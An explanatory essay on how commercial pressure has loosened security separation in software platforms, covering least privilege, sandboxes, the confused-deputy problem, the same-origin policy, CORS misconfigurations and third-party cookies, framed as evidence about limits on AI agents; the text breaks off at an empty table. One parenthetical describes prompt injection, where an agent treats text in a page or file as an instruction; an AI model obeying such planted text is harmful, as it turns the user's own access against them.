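# How commercial pressure loosens security separation in software platforms, and what that implies for limits on AI agents

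## Separation in software and the commercial reasons to loosen it

A software platform, such as Windows, a web browser or a phone's operating system, is a program on which other people's programs run. A platform may hold someone's bank session, a game from an unknown developer and a document from a stranger at the same time, and its maker sets rules to keep each from getting at the others. A rule that keeps one program, website or user's data out of reach of another is a *separation norm*. Many people never open the settings, so much depends on the *default*, the setting that applies when the user or administrator chooses nothing.

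Platform makers have often loosened these norms to let more cross a boundary, and have sometimes tightened them again later. One reason is *commercial pressure*, the prospect of gaining or losing users, developers, advertisers or revenue. The makers of AI agents now face the same choice. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Giving an agent more access lets it do more for its user, but also more damage. How the makers of older platforms handled their defaults is some indirect evidence of how long the limits on agents will last.

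### How separation works

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for shared computers. One is *least privilege*, which gives each program and each user only the access that the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may deny that list to the reservation agent so that police requests for it go to a manager of the right rank. The rule is useful even when agents are honest, because it limits the damage an accident can do. It also leaves fewer places to look when someone misuses a privilege.

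Another of the eight principles is *fail-safe defaults*, which means that the system denies access unless there is a stated reason to grant it. Smith (2012), looking back at the principles, gave the example of a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can enter from outside and which people inside may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default because people notice some mistakes sooner than others. If a designer forgets to grant access that a program needs, the program fails and someone soon complains, but forgetting to forbid access may go unnoticed because everything still works. They did not draw the commercial implication, which is that wrongly denying access annoys customers immediately, while wrongly allowing it annoys nobody until an attacker exploits it.

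A *sandbox* applies both principles to a single piece of code by confining it so that it can reach only what someone has given it. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) worried about the viewers that browsers used to open downloaded documents. One viewer, ghostscript, contained a full programming language with access to the whole file system, and in older versions a malicious file could start other programs and read or overwrite the user's data. Their program, Janus, intercepted the viewer's requests to the operating system and refused any that the policy did not explicitly allow. A subverted viewer could then damage little beyond its own window and temporary files.

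Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, treats web pages in much the same way. The process that handles a page's contents runs with almost no rights. When it needs something from outside the sandbox, a privileged process called the broker checks the request against a list of rules, then carries it out, alters it or refuses it. A sample rule in the design document allows read-only access to files in one log folder if their names match a certain pattern. Even a strict sandbox therefore has exceptions, and someone at the platform decides what they are.

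Access rules can also fail when every part of the system obeys them, because a user may be able to direct a program to use access that the user lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

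The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*. (AI agents have a version of this problem in prompt injection, where an agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction.) Hardy proposed replacing file names with *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have given one to the compiler.

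Hardy's account also shows why defaults are hard to adjust later. Tymshare's programmers made secure programs insecure whenever they widened the rule for opening files, and broke legitimate programs whenever they narrowed it. The last time Hardy wrote the rule out, it needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### Anderson's argument

Strict separation burdens people every day. Lampson (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, estimated that most of the burden of security is the time users spend typing passwords, responding to warnings, and finding ways round the rules to get work done. He added that, for developers, security interferes with features and time to market. The losses from breaches are harder to estimate. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) concludes in its abstract that people judge from experience how little security they can get away with.

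Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, turned complaints like these into an economic argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He held that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical failings do.

A platform becomes more valuable to each user as others join, because a larger user base attracts more software, which in turn attracts more users. Once developers expected the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first, and buyers chose the PC for its software. Customers who have bought programs and trained their staff then find it expensive to leave. Anderson later illustrated this lock-in with an example in *Economics*, a chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*. A firm with 100 staff has paid $150 a head for Microsoft Office, or $15,000. The firm will move to a free rival if retraining and file conversion would cost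 less than that, but Microsoft can raise its price if they would cost more. Software is also expensive to write and almost free to copy, so a price war between equal competitors pushes prices towards zero. Together, these conditions tend to leave one dominant firm, and a vendor that arrives late may find the market already taken.

To win such a race, a vendor has to attract developers even more than users, because people buy a platform for the programs that run on it. Security is a handicap because confining applications makes them harder to write, and developers can move to another platform. Anderson pointed to Windows 95 and 98, which shipped with little or no security support, and to Windows NT, whose access controls were often irrelevant because most applications either ran with administrator privileges or needed dangerously powerful system services. These incentives led to the policy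 "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which Anderson thought perfectly rational for a firm in that position, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

He was building on Odlyzko's *Smart and stupid networks* (1998), which argued that Microsoft and the Internet both won by giving developers a very good deal while hiding the burden on users. One of Odlyzko's examples is a failure of separation in Windows, which let developers overwrite DLLs, files of code that several programs share. Other programs then stopped working, and users had to figure out what to reinstall and in what order.

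Buyers do not punish a vendor for this, partly because they cannot tell how secure a product is. Anderson applied the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so the price drops to $1,000 and only the bad cars are sold. A vendor that spends money on security buyers cannot see is in the same position as someone selling a good car in that market.

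The losses also tend to fall on other people. Anderson and Moore's survey, *The Economics of Information Security*, observes that systems are especially prone to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. Their evidence comes from bank cards. In the United States, a bank facing a disputed transaction had to show that the customer was cheating or refund the money. British banks could generally avoid refunds by insisting that their systems were secure. They spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and grew careless.

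A vendor's incentives change once it has won the race. Anderson and Moore expected a dominant vendor to add security, possibly more than anyone needed, in forms that tie customers in. Microsoft did tighten its security. According to *Economics*, security problems eventually annoyed its customers so much that in 2003 Gates halted development until all the engineers had taken a course in secure coding.

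Anderson developed the argument with Windows in view, so the history of Windows cannot also serve as a test of it. In *Security Economics* (2012), he recalled that his early audience was struck by the idea that Microsoft's engineers were not careless, and that the company had needed developers to beat the Mac and OS/2, IBM's competing system. He later extended the pattern to IBM mainframes, telephone exchanges and early Symbian phones, but only in a sentence. In his retrospective, Smith saw no real market for simplicity in commercial software, because vendors live by selling improvements, but he also noted that much of the free software community is caught in a similar cycle. Some of what looks like commercial pressure may therefore be what programmers do anyway.

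### A small model of the decision

The model below is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers, and is much cruder than economists' formal models of security under platform competition. Suppose that a vendor can loosen a default and so gain *g* per user each year, from extra sales, developers or advertising. Users suffer expected harm *h*, the chance of a bad event multiplied by its cost. The vendor bears a share *s* of that harm, through lawsuits, refunds or lost reputation, and users bear the rest. The vendor loosens when

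*g* > *s* × *h*

even if *g* is smaller than *h*, in which case vendor and users taken together lose.

Suppose loosening exposes each user to a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a $500 loss, so the expected harm *h* is $5. Let the vendor's gain *g* be $2 per user and its share of the harm *s* be 0.1. The vendor loosens the default because it gains $2 and pays only 50 cents, while each user is $4.50 worse off. The combined loss is $3 per user, or $300 million a year on a platform with 100 million users, even though nobody has miscalculated. The vendor would keep the strict default only if *s* rose above *g*/*h*, which is 0.4 here. Liability law or a few large customers threatening to leave could raise *s* that far.

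If *s* is 0.5, the vendor's share of the harm is $2.50, more than the $2 gain, so a vendor with no competitor stays strict. Now suppose the vendor has a rival of equal size, and that when only one of them loosens, a tenth of the strict vendor's customers leave for the looser platform. If each customer is worth $10 a year in profit, that shifts $1 per original customer from the strict vendor to the looser one.

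| Choice | First vendor's profit per user | Second vendor's profit per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay strict | no change | no change |
| Only the first loosens | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Both loosen | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

(The figures leave out the small extra gain and harm on the customers who move.)

Each vendor earns more by loosening separation, whatever the other does, so both loosen and both end up poorer than if neither had. A stricter vendor loses customers until it loosens too, rather than forcing its rival to tighten. This assumes that customers move to the vendor with more features. If a tenth of them left the looser vendor instead, strictness would be more profitable, but customers would have to be able to tell which vendor was looser, and the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market could not tell good cars from bad ones.

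So far the model gives users nothing but harm, which is unfair to loosening. Let them gain *b* from whatever the looser default makes possible. Loosening is then worthwhile overall when *g* + *b* exceeds *h*. With *b* at $4 and the other figures as in the first example, $5 of harm buys $6 of benefit, and the strict default was the mistake. (Users would still be 50 cents short, since the vendor pockets more than the whole surplus.)

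Looser separation has real benefits. Odlyzko credited the openness of the PC and the Internet with a great deal of creative work by individuals and small groups, including the spreadsheet VisiCalc and the web browser Mosaic. Lampson remarked that a computer with no network connection is probably secure enough for most purposes but not very useful, and that forcing security on users means less useful work gets done. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles, which they offered as warnings, not absolute rules.

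### Five questions for each case

The values of *g*, *h* and *s* are not given in real cases. Five questions provide indirect evidence about them, for both old platforms and AI agents.

1. What was the strict default? Some platforms never had one. DOS, the system Microsoft sold before Windows, had no protection at all, so there was nothing to loosen.
2. Who wanted it changed: users, outside developers, advertisers or the vendor itself?
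3. What evidence shows a commercial motive, as opposed to usability, compatibility or error?
4. What harm followed, and who bore it?
5. What later tightened the default, if anything did?

Motive is the hardest of these to establish. A vendor may remove a warning because people no longer read it; Lampson said the most common approach among users was to say OK to any question about security. A vendor may leave a hole open because closing it would break working programs, as Tymshare's restrictions did, or the hole may be a bug that nobody chose. The categories also overlap, since compatibility keeps developers and developers bring revenue. The strongest evidence of a commercial motive is a record of the decision-makers discussing rivals, developers or income. A change that closely follows a competitor's move is weaker evidence. Later profit is very weak evidence, because almost any decision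 at a successful company looks profitable in hindsight.

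## The same-origin policy, its exceptions and CORS

The *same-origin policy* is the browser rule that a script from one origin may not read data belonging to another. An *origin* is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. The pages `https://bank.example/accounts` and `https://bank.example/help` share an origin. `http://bank.example` has a different origin because its scheme differs, as does `https://www.bank.example` because its host name differs.

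Netscape introduced the same-origin policy in 1995, in version 2 of its Navigator browser, soon after adding JavaScript, the language that lets a web page run programs. Before that, any page could already link to other sites and display their images. Chen, Jiang and colleagues explain in *We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests* (2018) that this had raised no direct security concern because the browser displayed the images but the page could not inspect them. JavaScript made inspection possible, and Netscape's rule restricted reading but still allowed linking and embedding, so the web's strict default had large exceptions from the start.

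### What the policy stops

Suppose a woman logs in to bank.example and then opens attacker.example in another tab without logging out. The bank recognises her by a cookie, a short piece of text that its server gave her browser and that the browser sends back with each request to the bank. A script on the attacker's page requests `https://bank.example/accounts`. The browser sends the request with the cookie, and the bank replies with her balance. The browser applies the policy only after the reply arrives. It compares the script's origin with the bank's, finds that they differ, and does not let the script read the reply. Without the policy, a malicious site could read its visitors' Gmail and private Facebook messages, according to *Same-origin policy (SOP)*, a tutorial from PortSwigger, which makes security-testing tools.

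The request still reached the bank, however. A page from one origin may generally send requests to another origin but not read the responses. *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many web standards, explains that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites. An attacker can exploit this with a page containing a hidden form that is addressed to the bank's transfer page and has his own account number filled in. A script submits the form, and the browser sends the woman's cookie with it. Unless the bank makes some further check, the transfer goes through, even though the attacker cannot read the confirmation. This attack is called *cross-site request forgery*. In 2018 the usual defence was still for each website to put a secret token in its own forms that outside pages could not read.

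A page may also show images from any origin, though its scripts cannot normally read them. But when a news site loads a script from an advertising company, the browser runs it as part of the news site's page, with full read and write access, as Schwenk, Niemietz and Mainka point out in *Same-Origin Policy*. Sites accept this because they want shared code libraries, advertisements and visitor statistics from outside suppliers. If someone breaks into the supplier, every customer's page runs the intruder's code.

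No document defines the policy in full, and the W3C page begins by stating that there is no single same-origin policy. Schwenk and colleagues ran 544 tests in ten browsers of how a page and the content embedded in it could access each other, and the browsers behaved differently in about 23% of the tests. Zalewski (2008), in *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, written at Google, found that browser makers had added many poorly documented one-off exceptions for interactions that people wanted. Browser makers therefore created some openings in the policy deliberately and left others by oversight.

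### Exceptions before CORS

Netscape loosened the policy in 1996. Large sites spread their pages over several host names, such as orders.example.com and catalog.example.com, which the browser treated as different origins even though one company ran both. Navigator 3 let a script change a property called `document.domain`. If pages on both hosts set it to `example.com`, the browser treated them as one origin, and each could read and alter the other.

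Zalewski called the mechanism a "security tarpit". Once two subdomains cooperate this way, any other subdomain, including the least secure one, can set the same value and gain the same access. The danger is greatest on shared hosting services, where subdomains belong to different customers. Zalewski also found in tests that Firefox 2, Safari and early Chrome let a page shorten the property to a bare ending such as `com`, which unrelated companies share. Browsers no longer allow that.

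`document.domain` did not help two companies that wanted to exchange data. Zalewski described developers exploiting known browser bugs or relaying everything through their own servers, which was slow. A neater trick, JSONP, appeared around 2005 and relied on the freedom that browsers give to scripts. Suppose a travel site wants a forecast from weather.example. The browser won't let it read the forecast as data but will let it load a script from any address. So the travel page defines a function called `show` and loads a script from `https://weather.example/today?callback=show`. The weather server wraps its data in a call to that function and returns `show({"temp": 12})`. When the browser runs this line, it passes the temperature to the travel page's function.

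With JSONP, the travel site receives a program, although it needs only a number. Chen and colleagues list two security problems with this method. The travel page has to run whatever weather.example returns and cannot inspect it first, so whoever controls the weather server also controls the travel page. The provider also needs its own check on who is requesting the data. If a mail service offered address books through JSONP without this check, any page could load the script while a user was logged in and collect her contacts.

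Plug-ins had their own versions of the policy. From 2003, site owners could relax the version in Flash, which many sites used for video and games, by putting a file named `crossdomain.xml` in the server's root directory. The file listed the domains whose Flash programs could read the site's data. This helped Flash developers who needed data from other servers, and it was safer than JSONP because they didn't have to run code from those servers. But one file could open a whole site, and an asterisk in the list allowed any domain. On a site with user accounts, the asterisk let a Flash program on any page fetch a logged-in visitor's private data.

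### How CORS works

*CORS* (cross-origin resource sharing) is a standard that lets a server specify which other origins browsers should allow to read its responses. The server does this in the headers, the lines of information that precede the content of a web request or response.

Suppose the bank lets customers use an outside budgeting site, budget.example, which reads balances from api.bank.example. When a script on the budgeting site requests a balance, the browser adds an `Origin` header with the script's origin. The bank's server checks this header and returns the balance with another header naming the origin that may read it. If the two origins match, the browser gives the script the balance. Otherwise it withholds the balance, as it would have under the original same-origin policy of 1995.

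| Header | Who sends it | Value in the example | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `Origin` | Browser | `https://budget.example` | Identifies where the script came from |
| `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` | Bank | `https://budget.example` | Names the origin that may read the reply |
| `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials` | Bank | `true` | Lets the script read a reply to a request that carried cookies |
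| `Access-Control-Request-Method` | Browser, in a preflight | `DELETE` | Asks whether the script may use this method |
| `Access-Control-Allow-Methods` | Bank, in reply to a preflight | `DELETE` | Grants it |
| `Access-Control-Max-Age` | Bank, in reply to a preflight | `600` | Lets the browser remember the answer for ten minutes |

The bank can also send an asterisk instead of a name, which lets any origin read the reply. This suits public information such as exchange rates. Browsers reject the asterisk when the request carries cookies, so in principle it cannot expose anyone's account.

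A *preflight* is a request that the browser sends first to check whether the server allows the real one. Web forms could always send ordinary GET and POST requests to any server, so the designers of CORS let scripts send similar requests without a preflight, and the browser checks only whether the script may read the reply. Forms could not send DELETE requests, so a script on budget.example that tries to send one to the bank, which might cancel a standing order, triggers a preflight. The browser sends the DELETE request only if the bank's server replies that budget.example may use that method.

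### How a server gives away logged-in data

A bank with one partner can write the partner's name into its server's settings. With ten partners it can't list them all, because browsers accept only a single origin, the word `null` or an asterisk in the reply. The bank's developers have to write code that checks the `Origin` header of each request and decides whether to allow it. The simplest code copies whatever value that header contains into `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`.

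The woman from the earlier example opens attacker.example while still logged in to her bank. A script on the page requests her balance from the bank, with her cookies included. The browser sends the page's origin, `https://attacker.example`, with the request. The bank's server copies that origin into its reply and adds `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true`. The browser then lets the script read the balance because the origins match. Every part of the system has followed the standard, but the attacker gets data that the same-origin policy would have blocked.

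The ban on combining the asterisk with cookies should have discouraged this kind of openness. But Chen and colleagues found that eight of the eleven popular software packages they examined for adding CORS to a website bypassed the ban. When a developer asked for the forbidden combination, these packages copied the `Origin` header instead. The developer's program then worked, but any website could read the logged-in data.

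More selective rules can fail too. Russia's mail.ru protected its main domain well but trusted all its subdomains, and the researchers found that one of them, lipidium.lady.mail.ru, would run a script supplied by an outsider. Through it they could read a user's name, email address and number of unread messages from the main site. (They tested this only in their own browsers.)

### How common the mistakes are

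Chen and colleagues started from the 50,000 most popular sites on a list kept by the company Alexa, and collected 97,199,966 subdomains. Of these, 481,589 used CORS, and 132,476 of those, or 27.5%, had at least one insecure setting. The main categories, some of which overlap, were:

| Setting | Who can exploit it | Share of subdomains using CORS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts all subdomains | Anyone who finds a hole in the weakest one | 17.5% |
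| Encrypted site trusts its unencrypted version | Someone able to alter network traffic | 12.7% |
| Checks only the end of the name | The owner of `attackexample.com`, if the trusted site is `example.com` | 6.8% |
| Copies the `Origin` header | Any website | 3.3% |
| Trusts `null` | Any website, using a specially restricted frame | 0.8% |
| Checks only the start of the name | The owner of `example.com.attacker.com` | 0.4% |

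The headline figure overstates the immediate danger, because the two most common settings are harmful only if the attacker has another way in. About 10.4% of the subdomains trusted a site that an attacker could control outright.

Golinelli, Arshad and colleagues later got a similar result in *Mind the CORS*, which tested home pages and login pages. Of 6,862 sites using CORS among the 50,000 most popular on another list, 2,014 (29.4%) had at least one flaw. The researchers also carried out the attacks and stole personal information and security tokens, though browser restrictions on cookies limited what they could take. Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers had begun to leave cookies out of most requests that one site's script makes to another, unless the site that set the cookie asks for the old behaviour. Firefox and Safari had not adopted that default, but some of Firefox's tracking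 protections had much the same effect.

The newest counts of CORS errors look far lower, but they are not evidence that websites have become more careful. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, crawled popular sites in September and October 2025 and found a CORS error on 96 of the top 10,000, just under 1%. In a much broader archive of the web, they found it on 69,546 of 24.8 million hosts, or 0.28%. They counted only the asterisk combined with permission for cookies, which browsers refuse, so the error breaks a feature instead of leaking data. Their percentages are also shares of all sites, including the many that do not use CORS, while the closest figure from 2018, 1.5%, is a share of only the subdomains that used CORS.

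Developers' habits probably cause some of the errors. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared popular human answers to programming questions with code written by AI models. In the human answers about CORS, insecure patterns outnumbered secure ones, and the answers usually recommended the asterisk, the quickest way to get a request through. The models more often listed the permitted origins.

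### Who wanted CORS

The first proposal dates from 2005 and came out of W3C's work on voice browsers, which let people use web services by telephone. Browser makers took it up for ordinary pages. In 2008 Zalewski called cross-site requests a "much-demanded extension", but that year's draft would have exposed some websites to new attacks, and earlier drafts had been worse. Mozilla dropped the feature from Firefox 3. Microsoft's competing design for Internet Explorer 8 left cookies out of cross-site requests, which Zalewski judged safer but less useful. He described the two camps as feuding and did not expect a quick result.

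In January 2009 some browser vendors shipped CORS while W3C was still discussing it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to either developers' requirements or competition between browsers. The version the vendors rushed out allowed only one origin per reply. When the 2010 draft called for lists of origins, no browser added them, partly because old and new browsers would then have behaved differently. Much of the error-prone code behind the 2018 figures exists because browsers don't support these lists. Microsoft eventually supported CORS with cookies in Internet Explorer 10.

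This sequence resembles the two-vendor model in the previous section, in which the stricter vendor loses customers until it loosens too, but it is still rather weak evidence of commercial pressure. Neither Zalewski nor Chen and colleagues quote anyone at a browser company on market share or revenue, and the disagreement they describe is about attacks and usefulness. For security reasons, Mozilla also withheld a feature that developers wanted, at a time when it was competing hard with Internet Explorer. Demand from developers is well documented, and browser makers have commercial reasons to please them, but the record does not show that those reasons were decisive.

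### Whether CORS weakened the policy

Müller, in *Large Scale Analysis of CORS Misconfigurations*, says on the same slide that CORS lets servers "explicitly allow" access and that it "punches holes" in the same-origin policy. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters more depends on what developers would have done without CORS.

Without CORS, sites would still have shared data across origins, because JSONP, relays and Flash policy files were already in use. CORS is clearly a better design than JSONP because the requesting site receives data without having to run another site's script, and the provider can see which origin sent the request and respond accordingly. A server that sends no CORS headers shares nothing new, so the 1995 default still applies to reading.

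The default for sending requests did become looser. Scripts could now set nine headers on cross-site requests without a preflight, which no form could do. Chen and colleagues tested five browsers and found that four hardly restricted what these headers contained. They used this to attack services inside a victim's private network and to work out the size of the cookies a victim held for any website. They wanted a preflight for every request whose headers or body a script could change. By then, browsers followed the version of the standard maintained by WHATWG, a group founded by Mozilla, Opera and Apple, rather than W3C's. WHATWG refused to require the extra preflights because existing sites might break, and limited the size and characters of the headers instead.

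The misconfigurations are harder to assess. They expose data that careful configuration would have protected, but careless JSONP and Flash settings exposed data too, and none of these studies measured how much. CORS may also have led sites to share more than they would have with clumsier tools. The available evidence suggests that CORS replaced something worse but introduced a new kind of mistake that is fairly common.

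### Site isolation after Spectre

All these rules assume that the browser can keep data from a script once the data has arrived. In January 2018 researchers showed that this assumption was false when they published Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors guess at upcoming work. A script using Spectre could read memory in its own process even where the browser's checks forbade it. *Post-Spectre Web Development*, a draft from W3C's Web Application Security Working Group, tells developers to assume that a site can read any data that enters its process. That includes images from other sites, which pages could embed even before the same-origin policy existed.

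Google's main response in Chrome was Site Isolation, which puts each website in a separate process so that the bank's data is never in the memory of the attacker's process. Google turned it on for nearly all desktop users in 2018 and estimated that it increased memory use by 10 to 13%. On Android, where memory is scarcer, Google began a year later with sites where users type passwords. Hardly any users could notice the protection, though they could notice the extra memory use. Anderson's argument implies that a vendor still fighting for a market will avoid that kind of trade-off. Chrome was already the leading browser, though, and Anderson and Moore expected vendors in that position to add security.

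Chrome chose a boundary wider than an origin. It put mail.example.com and blog.example.com in the same process because either page might later set `document.domain` and request direct access to the other. In *Intent to Implement* (2018), Google engineer Mike West called the property "an unfortunate API", partly because it required this sharing. Netscape had added the property as a convenience 22 years earlier, and it now limited Chrome's defence against a hardware flaw.

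Browser makers also gave websites new headers to control who may embed their content. Adoption has been slow, as it usually is for protections that owners have to switch on. According to Web Almanac's 2025 *Security* chapter, a little over 2% of sites sent the most popular of these headers, `Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy`, and about four in five of those set it to allow every origin.

### The slow withdrawal of document.domain

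In December 2021 Daniel Vogelheim of Google proposed that Chrome ignore attempts to set `document.domain` unless a site sent a header requesting the old behaviour. The discussion, *Intent to Ship* (2021), shows how a browser maker decides whether to tighten a default. Almost everyone agreed that the change was good for security, but they argued about how many websites it would break.

Around the time of the proposal, about 0.5% of page views involved access that depended on the property. Reviewers thought that was high and expected the risk to be worse inside companies, whose old internal applications are poorly represented in public statistics. One developer wrote that his company's use of the property affected millions of users and that the company needed more time. By September 2022, after months of warnings and direct approaches to large sites, the figure had fallen to about 0.25%.

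Vogelheim then checked what would break by opening the nine sites that accounted for about half of the remaining use, with the property enabled and with it disabled. Seven looked the same, one lost the advertising frames on either side of the page, and one lost part of its main content. He also tested 50 pages from a wider sample, and three failed. Applied to 0.25% of page views, that failure rate gives 0.015%, or about one page view in 6,700. Yoav Weiss, one of the reviewers, replied that this was still about five times what the team was usually comfortable with.

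Vogelheim had planned the change for Chrome 101. According to Chrome for Developers, Google's site for web programmers, the target moved to version 106, then 109, then 112. Google suspended the change in April 2023 over a newly discovered problem, then moved it to version 115, which came out that July. The change did break some things, and a developer posting as Bruno on a software maker's forum reported that his login page hung in versions 115 and 116.

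Compatibility concerns were enough to delay the change to `document.domain`. Nobody in the discussion defended the property as a way to win users, and the one advertising failure that Vogelheim found does not seem to have affected the schedule. As Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected, people would have complained to Google about a broken page within days, but few would ever have traced a stolen account to two subdomains setting `document.domain`.

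Few sites seem to have needed the property by the end. In Web Almanac's 2025 crawl, 0.49% of desktop sites still set it, but it opened access between origins on only 0.0008%. Mozilla was more cautious than Google. In September 2023, Farre's *Intent to prototype* proposed that Firefox offer the stricter separation to sites that ask for it. In Chrome, websites can still restore the old behaviour by sending a header, and companies can restore it across all their machines with an administrative setting. In 2022, Vogelheim told a developer that Google had no plan to remove the header option.

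## Third-party cookies

A cookie is *first-party* if the site in the address bar sets it, and *third-party* if it comes from another site whose content the page embeds. The same-origin policy allows both kinds, since it lets a page embed images from any site and lets the browser send cookies when requesting them. Advertising companies used this to track people from site to site.

### How an advertiser recognises one reader on many sites

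Suppose a man opens news.example, which sells advertising space through a company called ads.example.

1. The news page tells his browser to load an image from ads.example, and the browser requests it automatically.
2. The request arrives without a cookie, so ads.example treats him as new. It returns the image with a cookie containing an arbitrary number, `id=7319`, which the browser stores.
3. The request also included a `Referer` header (the misspelling is official) with the address of the page he was reading. The company records that 7319 read an article about knee pain.
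4. The next day he looks at running shoes on shoes.example, which also uses ads.example. His browser requests another image and sends `id=7319` with the request. The company adds the shoe page to the same record.

ads.example now has a history of the man's reading on every site it serves, even though the news site and the shoe shop have exchanged nothing and the browser has returned the cookie only to the company that set it. It can show him shoe advertisements on the news site, or stop showing him one he has already seen five times. It learns his name only when he buys something or fills in a form on a site that shares the details, and it then attaches the whole history to him.

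If his browser had refused the cookie in step 2, ads.example could still have delivered both advertisements, but it would have had no number to connect the two visits.

### The 1997 standard

Netscape added cookies to its browser in 1994 at a customer's request. The browser accepted third-party cookies, so there was no strict default to loosen. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's standards, tried to create a strict default.

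A small IETF group started work on a cookie standard in December 1995. David Kristol of Bell Labs led it, and its members included Lou Montulli, who had written Netscape's original specification. By February 1996 the group had identified third-party cookies as a serious threat to privacy, though its members were only dimly aware of advertising networks. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, had worked out that embedded images could in theory be used to build profiles of people, and he persuaded the others that Europeans would object.

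The result was Kristol and Montulli's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (1997), usually known as RFC 2109. It calls a request "unverifiable" if the user has no chance to see the address before the browser contacts it, as with an image that loads automatically. Browsers had to refuse cookies from unrelated sites in such requests. They could offer a setting to lift this rule, but it had to be off by default. Kristol and Montulli thought it acceptable for two hosts under foo.com to share cookies, but not for a.com and b.com.

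The IETF's process was open to anyone, but the advertising networks learned late that it was writing a standard that affected them. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick, one of the new networks, told the working group that turning third-party cookies off by default was basically the same as banning them, because 99% of people would see no reason to change the setting. Yaron Goland of Microsoft added that small sites that depended on advertising might close. The group's mailing list received 69 messages on the subject in seven days before the chairman halted the discussion.

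Defenders of the rule replied that it threatened a business model, not advertising itself. Without third-party cookies, an advertising network can still choose and deliver advertisements, but it has to choose them without knowing which other sites the reader has visited. This was correct, but it is unlikely to have reassured companies that had built their business on that knowledge and could charge more for targeted advertisements. Another participant, Benjamin Franz, raised a harder objection during an argument about sharing cookies between sites. He argued that if the standard closed off the visible methods, sites would turn to hidden ones and users would have a false sense of security.

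Dan Jaye proposed a compromise, the "certified cookie". An outside auditor would vouch for what a company did with its data, and the browser would accept or refuse the company's cookies based on the user's preferences. The working group liked the idea as an addition to the strict default, but not as a replacement.

By August 1997 the discussion had stopped making progress. Kristol took the privacy rules out of the draft, got agreement on the technical part, and then put the rules back. To his surprise, nobody objected. The revised standard, RFC 2965, came out in October 2000 with much the same default, and the major browser makers largely ignored it.

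### What Netscape and Microsoft did

Netscape told the US Federal Trade Commission in 1997 that its coming products would improve cookie technology, but that it could not yet give details. It then added a setting for refusing third-party cookies but allowed them by default. Microsoft joined the discussions at about the time RFC 2109 appeared. Microsoft's Goland objected to the RFC's default for third-party cookies and argued that the IETF should not set requirements for a browser's user interface. Microsoft later released patches that gave Internet Explorer users more control over cookies, but backed off.

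Both companies had a technical reason to be wary of RFC 2109. When a server sent a cookie in the new format, Navigator read the cookie's name and value from the first item it did not recognise, while Internet Explorer read them from the last, so the same cookie worked in one browser and failed in the other. But this fault was unrelated to third-party cookies. Netscape's new setting shows that browsers could refuse those, so only the choice of default remains to be explained.

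Kristol argued that browser vendors allowed third-party cookies because of who their paying customers were. Netscape and Microsoft were giving browsers away to win the market while selling server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted advertising, most advertising networks wanted to target it, and third-party cookies were the easiest way to do that, so neither vendor was likely to anger its paying customers for the sake of people who got the browser free.

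He was on the losing side and inferred this without a statement of motive from either company. The episode is still much better evidence of commercial pressure than the history of CORS. An advertising network argued in writing that the strict default would damage its business, a Microsoft employee repeated the argument, and both browser makers then kept the looser default.

The harm was slower to appear. When journalists asked Kristol whether he knew of any actual violation of privacy, he had to say no. Then in January 2000, during its merger with Abacus Direct, a marketing firm with a large consumer database, DoubleClick was found to have compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and to be planning to sell them. A federal investigation followed. A count published in 2001 found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views, which could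 mean that they didn't mind or that they didn't know.

### Google's plan to remove them

Apple was the first large browser maker to restrict third-party cookies. It introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention in Safari in 2017, according to Poulton in *Paid Media Updates*, a marketing agency's newsletter. Safari now blocks third-party cookies by default, and Firefox blocks those of known trackers and isolates many others, according to Plausible, which sells cookie-free website analytics.

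Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would also phase out third-party cookies. Unlike Apple, it planned to give advertisers substitutes, called the Privacy Sandbox. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how these moved profiling from advertisers' servers into the browser. With the Topics tool, Chrome inferred a few broad interests from the user's recent browsing and shared some of them with advertisers, mixing in an occasional random one. With Protected Audience, a shoe shop could have Chrome add a visitor to an interest group, and Chrome later ran the auction that decided which advertisement to show. A third tool, Attribution Reporting, gave advertisers an approximate count of the sales that resulted from an advertisement without identifying the buyers.

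The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the plan in January 2021. The table combines Plausible's dates for Google's announcements with dates from the CMA's case page, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*.

| Date | Google | CMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
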